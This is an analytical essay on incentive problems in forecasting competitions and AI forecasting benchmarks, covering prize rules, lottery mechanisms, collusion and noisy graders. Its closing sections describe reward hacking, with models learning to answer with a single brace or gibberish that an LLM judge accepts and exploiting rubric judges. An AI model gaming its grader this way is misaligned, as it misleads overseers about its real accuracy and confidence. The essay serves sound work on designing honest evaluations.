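A contest can spread its prize money over many forecasters, as Metaculus does. Its tournaments use the Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score on a question and the average log score of everyone else. Suppose three people report 80%, 50% and 20%, and the event happens. Their Peer scores are +93, +22 and −115. The Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. A forecaster's own report doesn't affect the others' log scores, so the forecaster maximizes its expected Peer score by reporting its belief.

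The problem arises when scores determine prize money. Under the rule it introduced in March 2024, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores over the whole tournament, counting skipped questions as 0. Each forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of that total, and a negative total earns nothing. According to Metaculus, squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question.

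Splitting a prize pool in proportion to squared totals also rewards variance, because the average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance. Suppose the pool is $50,000 and the other contestants' squared totals add up to 9 million. A contestant can choose between a safe total and two gambles, each with even odds.

| Strategy | Possible totals | Average total | Expected prize |
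|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Gamble with the same average | 500 or 1,500 | 1,000 | $5,676 |
| Gamble with a lower average | 450 or 1,450 | 950 | $5,284 |

The last gamble lowers the expected score by 5% but raises the expected prize by almost 6%. The incentive to gamble is greatest for a contestant who expects a total of 0. Playing safe earns that contestant nothing, while a gamble that ends at −500 or +500 has an expected prize of $676, because finishing at −500 pays no less than finishing at 0.

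The previous rule was more extreme. It multiplied the share of the questions' lifetimes a forecaster had covered by the exponential of their total score, so each additional point multiplied the payout by about 2.7.

Squaring the total score rewards forecasts that differ from other people's, rather than extreme forecasts as such, because a Peer score varies more when the report is farther from the rest. Suppose a contestant with an expected total of 1,000 believes an event has a 70% chance and everyone else says 60%. If the prize is proportional to the squared total and the questions are independent, the best report is about 71%. If everyone else says 80%, the best report is about 69%, which is less extreme than the contestant's belief.

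These distortions are small and shrink as the expected total grows. For a contestant who expects a total of 5,000, the best report in the first case is 70.2%. This supports Metaculus's defense that its rule is "essentially proper" with enough independent questions. For a forecaster of steady skill, doubling the number of independent questions doubles the expected total and so quadruples its square, but it only doubles the variance. The share of the prize that comes from variance therefore shrinks as questions are added.

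This argument fails when questions are correlated. Suppose a bet raises or lowers a contestant's Peer score by 25 points on each of 40 questions. If the questions are independent, most of the gains and losses cancel, so the total typically moves by about 160 points. If all 40 depend on one election, the total moves by 1,000. Metaculus therefore gives highly correlated questions lower weights, especially when they belong to a group of questions on the same subject. With a weight of one fortieth each, the 40 questions would move the total by only 25 points. This works if the organizers notice the connection, which is easy in a group of questions about one election but harder when the same election affects separate questions about tariffs, court rulings and student loans.

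A contestant may also care more about rank than money. Metaculus ranks forecasters by their weighted totals without squaring them, so the tournament is still winner-take-all for anyone who only wants to finish first.

### Why the best forecaster may moderate

Many organizers assume that honesty becomes the best strategy once a contest has enough questions. The mathematician David Aldous wrote in 2019 that honesty is best in the long run. Monroe and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even for the best forecaster in the contest, which may gain by reporting probabilities closer to 50% than the ones it believes.

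In their example, every event is a biased coin. One contestant knows each coin's bias, and the others know nothing and report 50%. Suppose there are 100 events, the likelier side of each has a 60% chance, and the informed contestant has one rival. If the informed contestant gives the likelier side the same probability every time, they beat the rival under the Brier score when the share of events that go the likelier way is closer to that probability than to 50%.

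| Informed contestant's report | Share of events needed to win | Chance of winning | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the belief) | more than 55% | 84% | 0.240 |
| 55% | more than 52.5% | 94% | 0.243 |
| 51% | more than 50.5% | 97% | 0.248 |

Although the honest report has the highest expected score, it is the least likely to win. The informed contestant is already ahead, so it only needs to be on the right side of 50% more often than not, and a more ambitious forecast would only give it more ways to lose.

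The general argument is short. Suppose the contestant believes 90% and reports 70%, halfway between its belief and the rivals' 50%. If at least 70% of the events go the likelier way, a report of 70% is closer to the result than 50% is, so it wins. If fewer do, a report of 70% is closer to the result than 90% is, so it does better than the honest report would have done. The moderated report therefore wins in every case where the honest one would have won, and in some others too. Monroe and colleagues prove that a version of this still holds when everyone's reports are only close to honest. A contest with one far superior forecaster therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly truthful, however many events it includes. (The conditions of the proof can be met only with about 900 events or more, so this is a theorem about very large contests.)

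The gain shrinks with more events, though. With 1,000 events instead of 100, the honest contestant in the table would win more than 99.9% of the time, so moderating its forecasts could add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its chance of winning. The incentive never disappears entirely, but a contestant that cared even slightly about its score would ignore it.

With few events, an informed contestant's best strategy can be to randomize its reports. Monroe and colleagues solved the case of two events and two contestants. If the informed contestant believes that each event has a 40% chance, it reports 50% on both events 37.5% of the time. Otherwise it picks one event at random, reports 0% on it, and reports 50% on the other. It never reports 40%, and its average report is 34%.

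### When two contestants stay nearly honest

Monroe and colleagues also give conditions under which two contestants will report something close to their beliefs:

- Each thinks that it has a real but uncertain chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%.
- Each is unsure enough about the outcomes and the other's reports that the difference between their totals could vary widely.
- That difference varies smoothly, so that exact ties are negligible.

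Under these conditions, any single question can move the difference in totals only a little compared with its spread. Over such a small range, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score. Maximizing the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximizing the score, so the proper scoring rule works almost as intended. The theorem limits the misreport on every question, and the limit halves only when the number of questions grows sixteenfold.

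But adding questions also makes it clearer who is better, so the first condition eventually fails. Suppose one forecaster's Brier loss is lower by 0.005 per question on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. The better forecaster wins 69% of the time with 100 questions and 94% with 1,000. They count as close rivals only up to about 280 questions. After that, the weaker forecaster has a growing reason to exaggerate, and the stronger one has a reason to moderate.

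The theorem covers only two contestants. In a larger field, each good forecaster has to beat the best of several others, and Monroe and colleagues expect this to bring back the incentive to exaggerate. They suggest that organizers show less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind. They also conjecture that the best forecaster usually wins a large contest, even when nobody reports honestly. If so, a winner-take-all contest may be a reasonable way to choose a forecaster, even if the forecasts it collects are unreliable.

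### The FutureEval bot tournaments

AI systems now compete under these rules. In its FutureEval series, Metaculus (2026) runs three forecasting bot tournaments a year, each with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions. It also runs MiniBench, a $1,000 contest held every two weeks with about 60 questions, and luck has much more influence on who wins it.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed each one after an hour and a half. It scored only the forecast standing when the question closed, which avoids the timing problems described in the previous section. Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their Peer scores rather than their average, because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. Two bots that had answered only 51 and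 137 questions had averages high enough for the top five.

The winner, GreeneiBot2, scored 5,442 in total, and the tenth-place bot scored 3,750. If Metaculus squares those totals to set prizes, the winner's prize is 2.1 times as large, although its score was only 1.45 times as high. Even so, squaring gave the winner little reason to gamble on independent questions. Its published confidence interval implies that luck would typically move its total by about 550 points, which raises the expected square of the total by only about 1%.

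The first-placed bot finished only 149 points ahead of the second, and Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten was clearly ahead of the rest. With scores this close, a bot could have changed its rank considerably by taking more risk.

Metaculus also compares the bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site. To avoid the winner's curse, it picks the ten best bots on one set of questions and compares them with the professionals on another. The spring results support this precaution, since only six of the ten bots chosen on the first set were among the ten highest-scoring on the second. Some of that turnover came from missed questions, but much of it was probably luck.

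The two teams are now about equally good. Their head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome, averaged over questions. The bots trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie that summer, with the bots trailing by 0.26. Ranked as individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the tie depends on selecting the best bots.

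None of these results shows whether bots exaggerate to win prizes. The closest evidence is a survey of bot makers after the spring tournament, reported in Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*. Among 41 bots, those whose code made the forecasts more extreme tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation of −0.30, but this wasn't significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. Bots that capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum did neither better nor worse.

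Even a firm result of this kind would not settle the question. Developers often make combined forecasts more extreme to improve accuracy, because they think the average of several forecasts is too cautious. And a strategy aimed at winning should lower the average score while making very high and very low totals more common, so one would expect it to correlate negatively with the average. A better test would compare how widely the totals of the two kinds of bots vary.

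The evidence is clearer that some bot makers study the scoring formula. On questions with a numerical answer, a forecaster submits a probability curve, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true value. Some bot makers noticed that certain answers had to be whole numbers, so they submitted curves with a tall spike at each whole number and nothing in between. Metaculus calls these "porcupine" distributions. They are consistent with honest beliefs, since the answer can't fall between the spikes, but they earned points that human forecasters, who draw their curves on a screen, couldn't easily match. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

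The tournament reports give no evidence that bots bet on shared outcomes, and the survey didn't ask about it. Metaculus recalculated the spring ranking on the bot-only questions without the lower weights for correlated questions. The top ten bots stayed the same, except that the eighth and tenth swapped places. If large bets on the correlated questions had decided who did well, restoring those questions to full weight should have changed the ranking more. But this tests only the correlations Metaculus had already noticed, so it would miss a bet on something that linked apparently unrelated questions.

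## Contest rules that restore honest forecasts

Forecasters in a winner-take-all contest misreport because they try to maximize their chance of winning rather than their expected score. An organizer can align these goals by drawing the winner at random, with each forecaster's chance of winning increasing linearly with their score under a proper scoring rule. If that chance is a + b × score, where b is positive and the forecaster can't affect a or b, an honest report maximizes both the expected score and the chance of winning.

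The randomness is unavoidable. In a deterministic contest, the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. With one event and the rivals' reports fixed, a report can win in only four ways: always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so many of them must win in exactly the same cases, and an honest report has no advantage over others that win in the same cases as it does. Witkowski and colleagues use this counting argument to prove that no deterministic contest makes honesty strictly best, however many events it has.

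### A lottery for one event

A lottery that gives each forecaster a chance of winning equal to its share of the total score doesn't reward honest forecasts, because the total depends on the outcome. In this example, the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. A forecaster who believes 50% and faces a rival who reports 100% would expect to win 71% of the time by reporting 50%, but 74% by reporting 80%.

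Witkowski and colleagues subtract instead of dividing. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), which they first published in 2018, each of n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. Suppose two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.6 and the event occurs. Their scores are 0.99 and 0.84, so the first wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.84) = 57.5%, and the second with probability 42.5%. If the event doesn't occur, the second wins with probability 72.5%.

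The next table takes the position of the second forecaster, who believes 60%, and compares an honest report with a claim of certainty.

| Report | Lottery, event happens | Lottery, event doesn't happen | Lottery, overall | Highest score wins, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the belief) | 42.5% | 72.5% | 54.5% | 40% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 46.5% | 60% |

As with Metaculus's Peer score, a forecaster can't change the others' scores, so subtracting them doesn't affect its best report. This holds even if the forecaster thinks a rival knows more. Attitudes to risk don't matter either, because there is only one prize and everyone prefers a better chance of winning it.

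The method needs a score with a fixed range, so it can't use the log score. It is also a weak way of finding the best forecaster. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster wins a contest with 100 entrants at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other strictly honest contest for one event and two forecasters picks the better forecaster more often.

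### A lottery for every event

With many events, the organizer could pick one at random and hold the lottery on that. Honesty stays optimal even if the events are closely related, but the 2/n ceiling remains. To find the best forecaster more reliably, Witkowski and colleagues designed a second version, I-ELF:

1. For each event, calculate every forecaster's chance with the formula above.
2. Draw one forecaster using those chances and give it a point.
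3. Award the prize to the forecaster with the most points, breaking ties at random.

Better forecasters win more points on average, so if the events are independent, the chance that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches 1 as the number of events grows. The organizer can also publish a ranking by points, and forecasters can answer at different times, as long as the organizer waits until all the forecasts are in before holding any draws.

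Honesty is optimal here only under what the paper calls belief independence: learning how one event turned out, and what the others had forecast for it, must not change a forecaster's beliefs about the other events or the forecasts for them. The condition matters because a point is valuable only if it decides the contest. Suppose that, between two forecasters, the point for an event would be decisive with probability d₁ if the event happens and d₀ if it doesn't. Then

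best odds = belief odds × d₁/d₀.

If events are unrelated, the point is as likely to be decisive when the event happens (d₁) as when it doesn't (d₀), and the honest report is best. But suppose a rival has bet everything on one candidate winning an election. If that candidate wins, the rival will probably be too far ahead for one point to matter, so the other forecaster should answer as if the candidate will lose. If it believes an event has a 50% chance, and the point is twice as likely to be decisive when the event happens, its best report is 67%.

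Real political and economic questions rarely meet the condition. Swing states tend to move together, and today's share price affects tomorrow's. The condition can fail even for unrelated events, because a forecaster who is unsure how good its rivals are will learn something about them from each result. Developers usually have this uncertainty when they enter a contest against unfamiliar models.

### Follow the Regularized Leader

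The event lottery also needs many events. Suppose one of 100 forecasters is perfect, the other 99 are always confidently wrong, and there are 100 events. The perfect forecaster gets two points on average and each of the others gets about one, but there is a more than 80% chance that the luckiest of the 99 gets at least four.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, took a different approach from online learning, the study of algorithms that repeatedly choose among advisers. Follow the Regularized Leader spreads its choice over several candidates instead of always taking the current leader. It sets the chances to maximize the expected total score minus a penalty for concentrating on a few candidates. With the most common penalty, the method is called Multiplicative Weights, and each forecaster's chance of winning is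 proportional to

exp(η × total score),

where the organizer chooses η, a small positive number. If η is 0.1, a lead of ten points makes a forecaster e (about 2.7) times as likely to win as its rival.

This chance follows a curve as the score changes, but one question can change the total by at most one point, and the curve is almost straight over so short a range. Honest reporting is therefore almost optimal. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. With η at 0.01, that keeps reports within four percentage points of the belief.

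The actual distortion is much smaller. On independent questions, the best odds to report differ from the odds the forecaster believes by a factor of at most exp(2η × gap), where the gap is the difference between the forecaster's report and the most distant rival's. This limits the shift in the reported probability to about 0.3 percentage points when η is 0.01 and about 3 points when η is 0.1.

The proofs also give numbers of independent events that are enough to pick, with 90% probability, a forecaster whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best:

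| Forecasters | Event lottery | Multiplicative Weights | Highest total, if everyone were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 410,000 | 152,000 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 64 million | 244,000 | 2,300 |

The number of events the lottery needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters, while the other two need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer events may be enough. But 0.1 is a very loose target, because in the earlier example of 1,000 questions with evenly spread probabilities, knowing every true probability improved the Brier score by only 0.083 over always saying 50%. Tightening the target to 0.01 multiplies every number of events in the table by 100.

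Direct calculation gives a better idea of typical performance. The two close rivals from the previous section have Brier losses that differ by 0.005 per question on average. The table shows how often the better one wins if both report honestly.

| Independent questions | Highest total wins | Event lottery | Multiplicative Weights, η = 0.01 | Multiplicative Weights, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
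| 1,000 | 94% | 56% | 51% | 62% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 69% | 62% | 99% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Forecasting tournaments for AI systems have a few hundred questions. At that size, either method would produce honest reports, but the contest would lose most of its ability to tell two close rivals apart. Multiplicative Weights with η around 0.1 seems better, because reports would be a few points less honest but the contest would be much more accurate.

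Both methods also work when an organizer must rely on one forecaster per round and the forecasters want to be chosen as often as possible. Multiplicative Weights keeps reports nearly honest here. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) make them exactly honest by redrawing the lotteries for all past rounds before each choice (*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*). Over time, the organizer's average loss approaches that of the best forecaster, but this result again assumes belief independence.

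### Contests without a draw

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used either method, and they think the randomness is one important reason. A developer who had the best score but lost the draw would find the result hard to accept, and a second draw could give a different winner.

WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd) is an alternative that doesn't use a random draw. It compares each forecast with a combination of the other contestants' forecasts, with weights chosen to fit the outcomes of the other questions. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. An expert who said 6% would normally get a Brier loss of 0.88, but if the combined forecast was 4%, the loss under WOMAC is 0.0004. This method removes much of the luck from the scores. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted performance on new questions better than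 ordinary scores did.

The case that WOMAC encourages honest forecasts is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when the organizer scores forecasts against the true probabilities, which no organizer knows, but they do not prove this for WOMAC itself. They also assume that the questions are independent. If every question depended on the same hidden coin flip, the most accurate contestants would be those who had bet on the right side, and the combined forecast would shift toward their bets.

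### When events are correlated

No contest can cope with unlimited correlation between events, because a thousand copies of one coin toss reveal no more about who forecasts best than a single toss. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, therefore ask how much correlation Multiplicative Weights can tolerate. They limit correlation with two numbers, b and c. Each event may depend strongly on a block of up to b events, including itself, and learning the outcomes of all the events outside the block may change its probability by at most c.

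Under these conditions, reports stay within (3b + 1)η + c of beliefs, and the number of events needed grows with b². If events come in related groups of ten, the guarantee requires 100 times as many events as it would if they were independent.

The paper's main example is the election of US representatives, with each state as a block and c standing for the national mood. California has 52 House seats, so b² would be about 2,700, far more than the 435 representatives the whole country elects. Choosing a forecaster within 0.1 of the best also requires c to be at most 0.005, so knowing every result in the other states could change the probabilities in a California race by only half a percentage point. Learning of a national swing usually changes forecasts by far more than that.

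The theorem does not cover the hidden coin from the previous section. After seeing enough flips, a forecaster would change its probability for the remaining flips from 50% to 33% or 67%, so c would have to be about 0.17. Also, within a single test, no rule can distinguish a contestant who reports 67% on every flip as a gamble from one who knows how the hidden coin landed, because their forecasts and scores are identical.

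### Duplicate entries and collusion

In an event lottery with n entries, each entry starts with a 1/n chance of winning, so a developer can raise its chance by submitting copies of its model. If ten equally good models compete, each wins 10% of the time, but a developer that enters five copies against the other nine wins 5/14 of the time, or 36%. Multiplicative Weights has the same weakness. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the organizer has to limit entries per developer or make a developer's entries share one chance. Both require knowing who is behind each entry.

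Extra entries help a developer in ordinary contests too, but only if they differ. The Kaggle basketball contest mentioned earlier let each participant submit two models. On questions that depend on one hidden coin, a developer could use two entries to bet on both sides, and one of them would probably beat every honest forecaster. The single-event lottery removes this incentive because a developer's combined chance of winning rises with the sum of its entries' scores, so it does best by reporting honestly in every entry.

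Separate contestants can also gain by coordinating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of three experts who believe that the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. If an organizer pays each of them 1 minus the Brier loss, honest reports earn them 2.38 in total if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If they all report the average, 60%, they earn 2.52 or 1.92. Their total rises by 0.14 either way, and they can split the gain. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, show that forecasters can also gain by coordinating when scores are relative to those of other forecasters, as in the event lottery. In a single-event lottery with ten entrants, the three experts would raise their combined chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points by all reporting 60%, whether or not it rains.

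The average is often a good forecast, so the main harm is that the organizer loses information. The organizer cannot tell from three identical reports that one expert was almost sure of rain, or learn which expert to trust.

*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) constructs payments that reward honest forecasts and under which no group of experts can guarantee itself a larger total by colluding. Experts could still collude to raise their expected payments, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) gives payment rules that prevent this too. The rules in both papers pay every expert, so an organizer with a single prize can't simply adopt them.

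### Simpler options for an AI benchmark

An organizer who is willing to divide the prize can skip the draw and use the ELF formula to set each entrant's share of the money instead of its chance of winning it all. Honest reports then earn the highest expected payment even if the questions are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This assumes that entrants care only about the expected payment and not about risk, which is reasonable for small amounts of money.

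Linear payments would differ little between entrants. With a $50,000 pool and 100 entrants, an average model gets $500, and one whose Brier loss is 0.02 lower than the others' average gets $510. Magnifying the differences would make some payments negative, and replacing those with zero would again give entrants near the cutoff an incentive to gamble. Witkowski and colleagues point out that organizers prefer one large prize because it attracts publicity and is cheaper to administer. Linear payments also don't discourage gambling by a developer that mainly wants to announce that its model came first.

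For that developer, how the results are presented matters more than the money. Benchmark organizers can publish each model's score with a margin of error and avoid ranking models whose scores are too close to tell apart. A lucky gamble then earns less attention, although a developer may still gamble to get into the top group.

The margin of error has to allow for correlation between questions. If 1,000 flips depend on one hidden coin but a benchmark treats them as independent, a model that bet on the right side will appear to beat the calibrated forecaster by more than five standard errors. The usual correction treats each set of related questions as one observation, but this test has only one set, so the correction can't estimate how much luck contributed.

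Testing over several separate periods provides the missing observations. In the previous section's example, the chance that at least one of twenty gambling models beats the calibrated forecaster is still about two in three after ten periods, but it falls to 11% after twenty and 5% after thirty. Separate periods also help distinguish a gambler from a model with real knowledge, because only the knowledgeable model will keep being right.

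Of these options, testing over separate periods deals most directly with correlated bets, but it takes time. Using past periods would be quicker, but the model may already know what happened in them. Paleka and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o knew of events after its stated cutoff date. Restricting a model's searches by date doesn't fully solve the problem. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because of its later fame. The safe choice is to use only questions that resolve after a model's release. Ten quarterly rounds would take two and a half years, and by then developers would have replaced most of the models. A benchmark can still publish each period's scores separately so readers can see whether a model's lead comes from one good quarter.

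## Predicting the grader instead of the event

Even the best contest rule rewards honesty only about the outcomes that a grader records. The grader may be a person, a program, a data source or another language model. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that the grader will record Yes. If the grader is always right, that is the probability of the event. If not, the forecaster can improve its expected score by predicting the grader's mistakes too.

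### Random mistakes

Suppose the grader records the wrong outcome on a random share e of questions. It records Yes if the event happens and it gets the question right, or if the event doesn't happen and it gets the question wrong. A forecaster with belief p should therefore report

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

The table shows the best report when 5% of outcomes are wrong, and how much an honest report loses on average compared with it.

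| Belief | Best report | Loss from honesty, Brier score | Loss from honesty, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.0025 | 0.151 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.0024 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| 30% | 32% | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

If a grader randomly records the wrong outcome 5% of the time, the report with the best expected score is always between 5% and 95%, which gives the system an incentive to make its forecasts less extreme. The incentive is slight under the Brier score but strong under the log score for rare events, because a report of 0.1% scores −6.9 whenever the grader wrongly records Yes.

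Paleka and colleagues show that a much cruder strategy also beats honesty under the log score. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster clamps its reports by raising any below t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. Its expected log loss is

½ + e − t(1 + 2e) − ln(1 − t),

which is lowest at t = 2e/(1 + 2e). With 5% errors, the best clamp is 9.1%, and it beats honest reporting by 2e − ln(1 + 2e), or 0.0047 per question. Adjusting every report with the earlier formula would gain 0.0069, so clamping captures about two-thirds of what is available. But the forecaster then says 9.1% for a one-in-a-thousand risk and for an 8% risk alike. An organizer who clips reports at 1% limits the damage from a wrong outcome, but the incentive to moderate remains.

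A model can learn this adjustment without information about the error rate, because its training updates depend on the recorded outcomes. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, warning that grading noise may affect a model's confidence.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels harm accuracy. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and that the loss was measurable even at 20–30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models trained with up to 30% wrong labels performed about as well as those trained with clean labels in most settings. Confidence is probably more fragile than accuracy. If the reference answer is wrong for 30% of questions, the right answer may still earn the most reward on average,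 so a model can learn to give it. But a model that always gives the right answer would be marked correct only about 70% of the time, so it would score best by stating about 70% confidence.

### Correcting for a known error rate

An organizer who knows the error rate can make honesty optimal again by converting each report into the probability of a recorded Yes before scoring it. A forecaster who says 1% gets the score for 5.9%, which is the best score available to someone who believes 1%. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives a general version of this method, with the caveat that the resulting scores may still rank forecasters wrongly if their outcomes contain different amounts of error. Weather forecasters have long had this problem because their instruments are imperfect. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) compares several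 corrections.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score instead of the report. Averaged over the grader's mistakes, their score equals (or rises in step with) the one a perfect grader would have given. With 5% errors and the Brier score, a recorded Yes costs

[0.95 × (loss if Yes) − 0.05 × (loss if No)] / 0.9,

and a recorded No costs the same with the two losses swapped. A report of 1% then loses 1.035 if the grader records Yes and gains 0.054 if it records No.

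Both corrections need an accurate error rate. If the organizer assumes 5% when the true rate is 2%, a forecaster with a belief of 10% gets the best expected score by reporting about 7%, and one with a belief below about 3% by reporting 0%. With Liu and Chen's correction under the log score, the second forecaster's expected score would grow without limit as the report approached 0%, so converting the reports is safer.

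### Mistakes that a forecaster can anticipate

These corrections also assume that the grader is equally likely to err on every question. Suppose instead that the grader is always wrong on one recognizable kind of question, which makes up 5% of the test, and always right on the rest. A forecaster who notices this can report 1 − p instead of its belief p on those questions. If its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this improves its average Brier score over the whole test by 0.017. The best response to random mistakes at the same overall rate would improve it by only 0.0008, a twentieth as much.

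Automated graders have some predictable tendencies, though no real grader is entirely predictable. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them some months later. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents searched the web for each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. A human expert then checked 100 of the questions and found four mistakes, which puts the error rate at roughly 5%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The system had recorded the wrong answer to two of the four questions. It should have annulled the other two because the sources named in the rules had not published the data.

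On their own, the Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search snippets at face value without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. A forecaster trained on such outcomes would score best by predicting what a search snippet is likely to report.

Many AI benchmarks use outcomes from prediction markets, which publish them in large numbers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 89.3% of questions from Polymarket correctly, while the answers people submitted were correct 98.2% of the time. The model had trouble with questions about the order of events and with questions that require transcribing a video and counting, such as how often Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally.

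### Disputed outcomes

Polymarket settles most of its questions through UMA, a blockchain protocol. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless another user challenges it. If someone does, holders of UMA's tokens may end up voting on the answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found disputes in only 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events (0.4%) up to October 2025, but those events accounted for $972 million in trading.

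In one prediction market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The token holders who settled the market ruled No. Even a trader who knew exactly what Zelenskyy would wear had to predict how the token holders would interpret the word "suit".

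Sometimes none of the outcomes listed in a prediction market matches what happened. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners but the market could pay out on only one.

Once a dispute has begun, models are fairly good at predicting the ruling. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed questions, and the best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final ruling on 90%. That figure may be inflated, because the models could search the web and were merely told to ignore anything published after the ruling. Predicting which questions would end in a dispute was much harder. On a test where half the questions were disputed, the best model got 57% right from the rules alone. A forecaster using models of that generation would therefore struggle to exploit disputes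 in advance.

### Models trained against a judge

For free-text answers, the grader is usually another language model that compares the answer with a reference. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model graded answers during training and a larger Llama model graded them during testing. The two agreed on about 97% of answers, and both were at least 95% accurate in manual checks. But such figures only cover the answers models gave when the researchers checked, and further training can push a model toward answers that the grader gets wrong.

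*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes such a case, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was trained on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer, and a small language model rechecked the ones the program rejected. The researchers had fine-tuned this judge, and it was more accurate in ordinary tests than the model they started from. After about 450 training iterations, the reward suddenly rose because the model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct.

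This showed up when GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Its scores diverged from the training reward and then dropped steeply. Scores from a different kind of judge, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

The original judge, before fine-tuning, was also easy to fool in tests, but no model exploited it in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer an explanation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. A model can only learn a trick that it sometimes tries, so learning depends on the trick's "exposure", which is how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Across 12 training runs in which a small model exploited its judge, the first trick to take hold had the highest exposure every time, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

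The researchers had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training to get those runs. Without that step, the model almost never tried the tricks and exploited nothing within 300 steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where the trick may be the only answer in a GRPO group that earns a reward.

These experiments rewarded correctness alone, but a reward for calibration would not have helped. One of the judges Lyu and colleagues tested accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems. Under RLCR, which adds a Brier term to the reward for correctness, a model that answers with the brace and states 63% confidence earns 0.63², or 0.40, on average. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04. If the same judge supplied the outcomes for evaluation, the stated confidence would match its acceptance rate, so neither the Brier score nor the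 calibration error would reveal the problem.

Longer answers give a model subtler ways to exploit a judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They then had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three rejected 39% of these credits early in medical training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges gave credit for half-met criteria, for claims an answer only implied, and for text on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. A judge with that last weakness would reward a forecaster for vague answers.

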